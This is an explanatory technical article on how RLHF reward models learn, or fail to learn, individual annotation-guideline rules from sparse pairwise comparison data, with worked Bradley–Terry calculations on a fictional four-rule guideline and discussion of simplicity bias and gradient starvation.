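# Which guideline rules a reward model can learn from sparse comparison data

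## How written rules become a reward score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives any answer from an AI assistant a single number, higher for a better answer. Developers train it on comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. They then adjust the assistant to write answers that score higher. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotators who make the comparisons usually work from a written guideline, and each instruction in it about what makes an answer better or worse is a guideline rule.

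A reward model usually doesn't receive the guideline itself as input. It can learn a rule only from comparisons in which the rule affected the label, so it may learn some rules fully and others partly or not at all. The rules it learns are plausibly those that come up often and are easy to check, but these two properties don't always occur together. A rule can be very easy to apply yet come up only once in ten thousand prompts, or bear on nearly every answer yet be hard to apply.

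### What annotators work from

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps: developers train a language model to follow users' requests, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. He treats as standard the recipe behind InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022.

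OpenAI's account of that project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), includes some of the guideline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The published instructions come from the final evaluations of the model. Annotators were to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, which included using clear language, avoiding "overly long or rambling answers", inventing no details in a summary and giving no bad real-world advice. The instructions give some guidance on weighing these aims when they conflict. Beyond that, annotators had to use their "best judgment".

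Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If one answer in a pair was more helpful and the other less harmful, an annotator who followed the instructions faithfully could prefer the helpful answer during training and the less harmful one during evaluation. Only the first of these labels would train the reward model.

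*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied what people want from an assistant that remembers things about them. Participants saw two answers side by side, chose among five options from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note explaining why. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and dropped the ties. These labels are noisy. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and when ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 judgments three days later, they favoured the same answer in 68.0% of them.

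Instructions can also set the order in which annotators apply criteria. In an audit of model answers in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two answers were otherwise tied. Under such an instruction, a formatting rule has no effect on pairs in which one answer is more correct, however strongly the rule is worded.

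### A guideline with four rules

A small guideline makes it easier to follow individual rules through the procedure. This one is fictional and belongs to no company.

| | Surface-checkable | Judgment-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | List rule: put steps in a numbered list. | Brevity rule: write no more than the question needs. |
| **Rare** | Pharmacist rule: when a child's medicine dose comes up, say to confirm it with a pharmacist. | Grief rule: correct a grieving user's factual mistake only if a decision depends on it. |

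Anyone can tell from the text whether an answer follows a surface-checkable rule, for example by looking for a numbered list. The pharmacist rule applies only when the question concerns a child's dose, but the prompt usually makes that clear, and the annotator then only has to look for one sentence.

A judgment-heavy rule depends on context, facts or the weighing of aims, so careful annotators may disagree about how to apply it. Suppose a user whose father has just died writes that his ship entered service in 1962, when the correct year is 1964. The assistant should let the error pass if she only wants to talk about him, but correct it if she is applying for a pension that depends on his years at sea. If she is drafting the eulogy, two annotators who know the grief rule well could disagree. The brevity rule raises a milder form of the same difficulty every day, since how long an answer should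 be depends on who is asking.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists abstract criteria among the common problems with preference data, because annotators who share the same values may still read a word like "helpful" differently. The paper recommends concrete rubrics with examples, and separate dimensions instead of one broad criterion. That helps, but making a rule more concrete can also change what it requires. The brevity rule could become "write at most 100 words", which is easy to check but worse for questions that need 300.

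### From a label to a score

No programmer can write down a formula for "no more than the question needs". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents RLHF as a way around this problem, in which a learned preference model replaces the hand-written reward function. Developers take a language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the comparisons. According to Lambert, most preference tuning uses the Bradley–Terry model for this fit:

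P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the prompt in question, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead for A gives a probability near one. Training adjusts the reward model so as to lower the following loss, averaged over the comparisons in the data:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

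Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. Answer A gives the steps in an 80-word numbered list, and answer B gives the same steps in a 200-word paragraph. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A 69% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.17 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than twice as large. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results, because the formula uses only the gap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore warns against reading a raw score as a measure of absolute quality.

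Say that the annotator chose A. She may have applied the list rule or the brevity rule, or both, or she may just have liked the tone. The loss has a place for two scores and an order, and none for her reason. To see what follows, imagine that the score is a simple sum of points for having a list and points for being short. Reward models with very different opinions about the two rules then fit her label equally well:

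| Points for a list | Points for being short | Gap: short list over long paragraph | Gap: long list over short paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The reward model in the bottom row has the brevity rule backwards, but the router comparison cannot expose the error. Telling the three models apart requires a pair like the one in the last column, where one response has the list and the other is shorter. So whether a reward model can learn a rule depends on having enough comparisons that separate that rule from everything else an annotator might have liked.

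Zhao describes a similar medical case, in which something like the pharmacist rule conflicts with brevity. An annotator prefers a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. Her label does not show how much she valued caution or concision, or which of two longer answers she would have chosen. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) make the general point that annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the reward model receives one signal "without any decomposition" into these parts. They add that the model may then learn superficial patterns, such as a preference for longer or more polite answers.

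Annotators sometimes rely on information that is missing from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this information hidden context and shows that it can cause preference learning to give strange or undesirable results. An annotator who looks up the year of the ship before judging the two replies to the grieving user is relying on hidden context, unless the reward model already learned the date in earlier training.

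*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real rates at which one answer beats another, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it occurs in the data. It also shows that some patterns of preferences cannot be reproduced by any set of scores, in which case the fit gives the nearest pattern that scores can express. The weighting does not account for a guideline's importance. A comparison about a child's dose has the same weight as one about the layout of router instructions, and there will be far fewer comparisons about doses.

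Researchers can record the reason for each preference if they design the data for it. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) compared answers to legal questions criterion by criterion. Where the supplied documents contained the answer, they checked in turn whether each response attempted the question, whether the documents supported it, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. The first criterion on which two responses differed decided the preference, and the researchers filed the pair under that criterion. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 had a winner. An AI judge rated the responses, which makes a fixed order of criteria easier to enforce than it would be with dozens of human annotators.

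Even when annotators record the reason for a preference, training does not use it. Franzone and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Its loss uses only the winning and losing responses. The InstructGPT annotators also answered yes-or-no questions about individual outputs, such as whether one gave harmful advice or made up facts, but the loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model includes only the ranking. Such records do not help a model learn the criteria, though they are useful for finding out afterwards which ones it learned.

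### From a score to an assistant

The simplest way to use a fitted reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the assistant's parameters unchanged. The assistant writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Oprea and Bâra propose their reward model for this kind of choice among candidate answers.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many prompts, this changes how the assistant tends to answer, without further labels from annotators. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage to train InstructGPT.

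Developers usually hold the assistant near its starting point with a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far its distribution of answers has moved. To compute it, one takes the answers that the assistant now writes and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Training then aims at the highest value of

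average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of moving away. Zhao derives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). For the two router answers, with their gap of 0.8, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.2. A modest lead in score can thus become something close to a fixed habit, and mistakes in the score grow by the same arithmetic, to the point where higher scores no longer mean better answers (overoptimization).

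The formula also implies that an answer with an old probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, and an extremely improbable answer will in practice never come up for the reward model to score. If the starting assistant never mentions pharmacists, even a reward model that has learned the pharmacist rule perfectly will have nothing to reward. Best-of-n selection has the same limit because it can only pick from answers the assistant has written.

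### Which of the four rules to expect

A reader who sees only the fictional guideline, and not the comparisons or the scores, has little basis for predicting which of its four rules the trained assistant will follow. All four are worded as plain instructions. If she ranked them by the harm that breaking them would cause, she would probably put the pharmacist rule first, but nothing in the training loss corresponds to that ranking.

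She would also have to be careful about attributing a habit to the reward model. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that includes training on example answers and, more recently, reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. An assistant that puts steps in numbered lists may have learned to do so entirely from the example answers.

The list rule is still the most likely to be learned and the grief rule the least likely. She would learn little from either result about why rules fail, because the list rule is both common in the data and easy to judge, and the grief rule is neither. The pharmacist and brevity rules are more informative because each has only one of these advantages. If rules fail because they are rare, the assistant will leave out the pharmacist, even though any annotator could have spotted the missing sentence. If they fail because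 they are hard to judge, it will write too much or too little, even though nearly every comparison had some bearing on length.

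## How many comparisons test each rule

A comparison is informative about a rule only if one answer follows the rule and the other doesn't. If two answers to the router question both use a numbered list, the list rule cannot explain why an annotator preferred one of them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that if the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional, no number of labels will show which values annotators prefer.

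### Counting informative comparisons

For any one rule, the count is a product of three numbers:

informative comparisons = total comparisons × share of prompts where the rule applies × share of those pairs that differ on the rule

Users largely determine how often a rule applies, since they write the prompts. When a rule does apply, a comparison tests it only if one answer follows it and the other doesn't. If an assistant follows the rule in a fraction q of its answers and writes both answers independently, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability is one half when q is one half, and close to zero when the assistant nearly always or nearly never follows the rule. So the data contain very little information about a rule that the assistant has not yet learned.

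Developers can change the share of comparisons that test a rule by changing how they generate answers. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and its pairs tend to differ in style, tone and whether the answer engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model asked for four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in content, such as whether the advice mentions the environment.

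### A frequent rule and a rare one

Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons under the fictional guideline. The list rule applies to 60% of prompts, and the two answers differ on it in half of those comparisons. The pharmacist rule applies to 0.2% of prompts, and the answers differ on it in a tenth of those comparisons, as expected if the assistant mentions a pharmacist about 5% of the time. When the answers differ on the list rule, annotators choose the one with the list 55% of the time, because other qualities usually matter more. When the answers differ on the pharmacist rule, annotators choose the one with the pharmacist sentence 70% of the time.

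If two answers differ systematically only in whether they follow a rule, the Bradley–Terry fit gives that rule a weight equal to the log-odds of winning, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels that favour the answer following the rule. With m informative comparisons, the standard error of this weight is about 1 / √(m p (1 − p)).

| | List rule | Pharmacist rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the rule applies | 60,000 | 200 |
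| Informative comparisons | 30,000 | 20 |
| Labels favouring the rule | 55% | 70% |
| Log-odds | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Standard error | 0.012 | 0.49 |
| Standard errors from zero | 17 | 1.7 |
| Total reduction in training loss | 150 nats | 1.6 nats |

The pharmacist rule has the larger weight, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.8, which includes zero, meaning no preference. Even if annotators favour the sentence 70% of the time, about 5% of 20-label sets will show an even split or a majority against it.

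The last row shows how much learning each rule reduces the total training loss. A reward model that ignores a rule predicts 50% for its informative comparisons and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, on each. A model with the right weight has an average loss of 0.688 for the list rule and 0.611 for the pharmacist rule. Multiplying the reductions by 30,000 and 20 comparisons respectively gives the totals. They are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a reduction of one nat makes the observed labels e, or about 2.7, times as probable under the model. Learning the list rule makes them about 10^65 times as probable, and learning the pharmacist rule makes them about five times as probable. Each pharmacist comparison reduces the loss 16 times as much as a list comparison, but there are 1,500 times as many list comparisons. The loss over the whole dataset starts at about 69,000 nats, so a developer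 watching the average wouldn't notice whether the model had learned the pharmacist rule.

Putting the pharmacist rule 17 standard errors from zero would take about 2,000 informative comparisons, or ten million ordinary ones at the rates in the example. It would be much less work for a company to write 2,000 questions about children's doses and make sure that one answer in each pair includes the sentence.

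Some effects in published datasets are much larger than that of the list rule. Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network to find up to 32 recurring differences between answers in each dataset, then estimated how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held equal. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, the answers differ in Markdown formatting in 45% of pairs, and using it raises the win rate by 19 percentage points. They differ in whether they refuse the request in 16% of pairs, and refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points. If these changes are centered on an even split, the two effects would save roughly 820 and 780 nats per 100,000 comparisons, so a strong effect can make up for a lower frequency. The rarest of their published examples, whether an answer to a question about abortion gives substantive information, occurs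 in 4% of PRISM pairs. Pairs that differ on the pharmacist rule are 200 times rarer than that, and a method limited to 32 features is unlikely to find that difference.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) ranks traits by how much human feedback encourages them, using a measure with a similar problem. The measure multiplies the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of a trait by the agreement beyond chance between the trait and the human labels. On 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), structured formatting ranked first with 0.17. The list rule in the example would get 0.03 and the pharmacist rule 0.00008, although annotators favour the pharmacist rule more consistently. The measure is a sensible way to describe what a dataset mostly encourages, but it is poorly suited to checking whether the labels reflect a rare rule.

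### What the calculation takes for granted

These figures assume that somebody has already named the rule, can mark which answers follow it, and has balanced all other differences between the two sides. A reward model has only the text and the labels. In the pharmacist example, the answer with the sentence won 14 of the 20 comparisons. Suppose that a thousand irrelevant properties, such as starting with a particular word, each appear in one randomly chosen answer of every pair. About 58 of them will match the labels at least as well as the pharmacist sentence does. Other comparisons would rule out many of these, but trained networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature, which may not be the rule.

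Other comparisons can also help a reward model learn the rule. Reward models start from language models trained on a lot of medical text, and such a model may treat "confirm with a pharmacist" as nearly the same as "see a doctor about this". Thousands of labels on medical caution would then help it learn the pharmacist rule. How much they help depends on which comparisons the model treats as similar. *ResponseRank* (2025), which describes a method for learning how strongly people prefer an answer, notes that a fitted model can relate two items or features meaningfully only if similar training comparisons connect them.

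### Rules that vary together

Suppose that every answer with the pharmacist sentence also opens with a cautious remark about children and medicines, and that every answer without the sentence lacks the remark too. Let x₁ be +1 if only answer A has the sentence, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ in the same way for the remark. If the score is a weighted sum, the gap between the answers is

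w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every pair, the gap is (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and the labels determine only the sum of the weights. The single router comparison left the same ambiguity between having a list and being short, but here more data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise, without showing how it is split between the two weights. An assistant trained with the wrong split could learn to open cautiously and never mention a pharmacist.

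*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) states that, for a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, the feature differences in the comparison data must span the whole feature space. Four rules therefore need at least four comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent. The paper also considers a learner that must discover several objectives from comparisons. A sufficiently varied set of comparisons can determine two objectives, except for which is which, but if there are three or more, infinitely many other sets of objectives fit the data equally well.

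Complete overlap is rare in practice, but partial overlap also weakens the test of each rule. If the differences on two rules have correlation ρ across the dataset, the number of comparisons that effectively test either one falls to roughly m(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9 with length, the list rule's 30,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 5,700. At 0.99, they are equivalent to about 600, and the rule's weight is only 2.4 standard errors from zero. The pharmacist rule would have the equivalent of fewer than four comparisons at 0.9.

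*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports this difficulty in real preference data. The researchers estimated how much each feature in a set affected human choices. Some of the estimates were so correlated that the separate effects "may be unreliable", so they reported a combined effect for those features. The other correlations were mostly below 0.3, which they took as a sign that the data was enough to separate the remaining effects. Findeis and colleagues found that factual correctness tends to occur with structured formatting, length, examples and confidence, but they caution that the AI model that labelled these traits may exaggerate the links.

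Pairs also hide disagreement among annotators. If half of them want numbered lists and the other half dislike lists just as much, the labels split evenly, as they would if nobody cared. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for a model in which the values people place on answers follow a joint normal distribution. Infinitely many correlation patterns among those values give the same results on pairs, but choices of the best of three answers are enough to recover the pattern. For example, suppose annotators choose among two similar answers with lists and one without. The one without wins about half the time if annotators are split, but a third of the time if nobody cares about lists. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT contain such three-way choices, but their training loss breaks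 each ranking into pairs.

### Annotator error

So far the annotators have applied each rule correctly. Suppose instead that with probability e an annotator records the opposite of the label that a careful reading of the guideline would give. If careful labels favour the rule in a share p of cases, the share in the data is

½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If careful annotators would choose the suitably brief answer in 70% of the brevity rule's informative comparisons, the rule's weight would be 0.85, the same as for the pharmacist rule. If real annotators misjudge a quarter of those comparisons, the share falls to 60% and the weight to 0.41. With 60,000 informative comparisons, the standard error is 0.008, so the data clearly show that annotators favour brevity, but the estimated weight is about half the intended one. Collecting more labels from the same annotators won't correct this, because the new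 labels will contain the same errors.

A rare rule therefore gets an uncertain weight, which may be too high, too low or about right, whereas a frequent rule that annotators often misjudge gets a precise weight that is too small. The grief rule can be both rare and often misjudged. With 20 informative comparisons and 60% of labels in its favour, its weight is less than one standard error from zero.

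Annotators' errors are unlikely to be random. An annotator in a hurry may fall back on a habit, such as choosing the answer that looks more thorough. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate what annotators value from how much attention they pay and what they choose by default. For any proposed set of values, some set of defaults would produce exactly the observed labels. If attention can vary from pair to pair, any scores that order every compared pair correctly will fit, so the labels may show which answers a rule favors but not how much weight the rule should get. According to the paper, neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind can solve this by itself.

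Forcing annotators to choose removes more information. When a short paragraph competes with a longer numbered list, an annotator may find the two equally good, or she may feel that the brevity rule strongly favors the paragraph while the list rule strongly favors the list. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows that forced choices erase the difference between indifference and conflict. Recording these states would take little effort and would show the guideline's writers where two rules need an order of priority.

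### Margin and connectivity

The count covers each rule separately, but a reward model has to learn all of them together. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed to do this depends on two quantities.

The margin is the gap between the true scores of two answers. A learned reward model ranks the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin. With a margin of 0.85, the error can therefore be about four times as large as with a margin of 0.20 and still leave the ranking correct, which makes rules that annotators feel strongly about easier to learn.

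Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that matter in use. Two candidate reward models can be compared by the mean squared difference between their predicted gaps. Connectivity is the smallest ratio, across all pairs of candidate models, of this difference on the training comparisons to the same difference on the test comparisons. A low value means that some pair of models makes nearly the same predictions in training but disagrees at test time. If the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences. It is zero if two rules always vary together in training but not in the test. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

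The choice of test comparisons matters a great deal for rare rules. Suppose two reward models differ only in the points they give for the pharmacist sentence, and one training pair in 5,000 differs on that sentence. If a general test set has the same share of such pairs, the ratio for these two models is 1, and a reward model that missed the rule entirely would lose very little test accuracy. If the test consists of medical questions and half of its pairs differ on the sentence, the ratio is 0.0004, and connectivity can be no higher than that.

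Pukdee and colleagues also computed both quantities for real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions. An existing reward model provided the test labels.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
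| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets emphasize safety, and their low connectivity may reflect that they cover too few of the distinctions in general instructions. SHP, which comes from Reddit, does better despite smaller margins. Four datasets are too few to establish a general pattern, though, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. In the researchers' synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

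One remedy for rare rules is to take an answer about a child's dose, add the missing sentence and label the edited version as better. These pairs isolate the rule, but according to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model may fit them badly, because it is sure to fit only when the winning and losing answers to a given prompt arise independently of each other. If the edited version wins every time, no finite weight minimizes the loss, so training will keep raising the points for the sentence until something else stops it.

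### Drawing pairs from larger groups

Developers also make comparisons with best-of-n selection. A judge picks the best of n answers, and the developers pair it with either the worst answer or a random one of the others. With n = 2 this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that raising n changes margin and connectivity in opposite directions.

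In the simplest version, where the losing answer is an independent draw from the assistant, the margin between answers A and B is n × ln(F(A) / F(B)) plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. F(A) is the share of the assistant's answers to the prompt that are no better than A, and F(B) is the same for B. If F(A) = 0.9 and F(B) = 0.6, the first term is 0.8 for n = 2 and 6.5 for n = 16. As n grows, the winners also come increasingly from the very top of the assistant's answers, so few comparisons are between two middling answers, and connectivity falls.

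The wider margins from larger groups outweigh the lost coverage when comparisons are few, but not when there are many. On synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, ordinary pairs beat groups of eight by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, larger groups also helped when comparisons were few and, unlike on the synthetic data, never did worse than ordinary pairs. There, 2,048 comparisons from groups of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs.

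Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large groups when labels are scarce. That advice counts picking the best answer in a group as roughly one label. They estimate the work at log₂ n pairwise judgments, or four for a group of 16, but four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 judgments. At 15 judgments each, the 2,048 comparisons would need about 30,700, far more than the 8,192 ordinary pairs. Large groups save labeling work only if annotators can quickly pick the best answer without comparing the answers pair by pair.

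A larger group of answers can raise the share of pairs that differ on a rare rule. If an assistant mentions a pharmacist in 5% of its answers, about 35% of groups of eight will include at least one mention. If the judge always picks an answer with the mention when there is one, and the loser is a random other answer, about 34% of pairs differ on the rule, compared with 10% of ordinary pairs. The 200 prompts about children's doses then yield 68 informative comparisons instead of 20. The gain is much smaller if the judge cares mainly about something else. The theory assumes a judge who never picks wrongly, which is a strong assumption for the brevity rule and a stronger one for the grief rule.

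Developers can also change which answers go into the group. The margin between two answers grows faster with n if the assistant writes many answers of intermediate quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by varying how common answers were in chosen quality ranges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding lower-scoring answers improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. For the pharmacist rule, intermediate answers might urge caution in general terms without naming a pharmacist. Those answers would also let the reward model distinguish the cautious remark from the pharmacist sentence, which the original 20 comparisons could not do.

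## Why training favours simple features over complex rules

A reward model can miss a rule even when the comparisons contain more than enough information to estimate its weight. The calculations for the list and pharmacist rules gave each rule its own weight, but a neural network doesn't start with a set of named rules. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the network's parameters in many small steps that each aim to lower the loss. When several features of the answers predict the labels, the network tends to rely on the simplest one and make little use of the others. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

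A network could count words instead of learning the brevity rule, which is more complex because it depends on the question and who is asking it. Word count would still predict most of the annotators' brevity judgments, because in most pairs the answer that says too much is also the longer one.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. In one, every example had 50 numbers and one of two labels. The first number was positive for one label and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the labels. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the label completely, but its values fell into five bands that alternated between the two labels, so separating the labels took four thresholds.

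To find out which numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a number's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple number, but shuffling all 49 banded numbers at once didn't affect its accuracy. This held for several types of network, and one type still relied on the simple number alone when there were 249 banded ones. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same amount of data when trained without the simple number.

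Image networks behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues joined pictures of a handwritten zero to photographs of cars, and pictures of a one to photographs of trucks. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a guideline rule, because its simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. A threshold on the simple number gave the right label 95% of the time, while each of the banded numbers always gave it. The networks still relied on the simple number. They labelled about 95% of new examples correctly, compared with between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples. Since they didn't use the bands, they had presumably memorized most of the exceptions. A reward model that did the same would judge brevity by word count and memorize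 the comparisons in which the longer answer was the right choice.

A network can also learn a complex feature but use it only after a simpler one has narrowed the choice. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained a network to label photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, each joined to a handwritten digit. Automobiles and cats always came with a one, so the digit narrowed the choice to two labels and the network needed the photograph to choose between them. When Du then combined digits and photographs freely, the network labelled 99% of the dogs paired with a one as cats. It had learned to use the photograph only to choose between the two labels that the digit allowed. A reward model could similarly learn to apply the brevity rule only between answers with the same formatting.

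These datasets were artificial, and the networks trained on them began with random parameters. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results hold more widely. A feature that is easy for an annotator to recognise is also not always simple for a network. A numbered list is easy for both, but an annotator can hear at once whether a poem rhymes, while a language model has no direct access to sound because it reads text as numbered fragments of words.

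### Gradient starvation

The loss function is part of the reason. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient from a comparison is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model gives the recorded winner. When the two scores are equal, this factor is 0.5. If formatting and word count already put the winner's score 4 points ahead, it is 0.018, or 28 times smaller. That comparison then adds almost no weight to a harder feature that also favours the winner, because the easy features already account for the label.

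Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation and proved a bound for a small network. In their setup, every example of one class has a common feature, and a fraction λ of those examples also has a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies an example's class with certainty. Yet when the network's log-odds for an example with only the common feature reach some value c, its log-odds for an example with only the rare feature are at most λc.

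| Confidence from the common feature alone | Limit for the rare feature, λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 72% | 52% |

If every winning answer about medicines had a cautious remark and a tenth of them also had the pharmacist sentence, then by analogy the sentence would get at most a tenth as many points as the remark, however reliably it marked a better answer. The proof needs strong assumptions, including data that a straight boundary can separate, but an experiment with real photographs had a similar result. Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs in a training set and darkened all the cats. The network classified new pictures perfectly if they had the same alteration, but it classified only 43.2% of unaltered ones correctly, which is worse than guessing.

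*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength under cross-entropy loss, a family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. The proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their parameters.

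In an accompanying experiment, the researchers shifted two groups of points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network then stopped learning the curved boundary that fitted the groups much better. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting made no difference. The network learned the curve again when the researchers penalized large outputs instead of large weights, because the straight line alone could then no longer bring the loss close to zero.

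Preference labels are much noisier than this. If annotators choose the answer with the list only 55% of the time, a reward model can't score lists 4 higher without a heavy loss on the other 45%. If the score is a weighted sum of rules that vary independently, and training runs to completion, each rule ends up with the weight the labels support. An easy rule can then delay the learning of a harder or rarer one but not prevent it.

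The pharmacist rule can take much longer to learn than the list rule. With plain gradient descent from zero, by the time the list rule reaches 99% of its final weight, the pharmacist rule has reached about 0.3% of its own. Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out comparisons no longer improves, and 20 comparisons in 100,000 are too few to affect that decision. A large network can also memorize individual labels, including the mistaken ones, which removes the remaining gradient even though the network hasn't learned the rule.

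### The cost of describing a rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to predict when a network will move from a simple feature to a complex one. They treat learning as a problem of compression. Someone who wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible can first transmit a model that predicts them, and then only the information that the model fails to supply. The total length is

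cost of describing the model + N × average cost of a label given the model

where N is the number of examples and a label costs −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. A complex model therefore gives the shorter total once N is large enough for its better predictions to save more bits than its longer description adds.

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimate its length from how quickly the network learns. They train the network on more and more of the data, measure how much worse each intermediate model predicts the next portion than the final model does, and add up the differences. A feature is simple in this sense if a network needs few examples to learn it.

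Experiments to test the theory used colored images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. Color was easy to learn but unreliable, while the digit's shape was harder to learn but predicted the label better. As the theory predicts, networks relied on color when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In a second version, the images also contained small watermarks that predicted the label even better, but only for a network that had memorized many separate patterns. With enough data, networks switched from shape to the watermarks. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks moved from one feature to the other gradually. More data can thus lead a network to learn a rule, or to replace that rule with a complicated pattern specific to the dataset.

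The same reasoning applies to the fictional guideline. Over 100,000 comparisons, the list rule saves 150 nats, or 217 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), and the pharmacist rule saves 1.6 nats, or 2.4 bits. If each rule took 20 bits to describe, the list rule would save that many bits after about 9,200 comparisons and the pharmacist rule after about 840,000.

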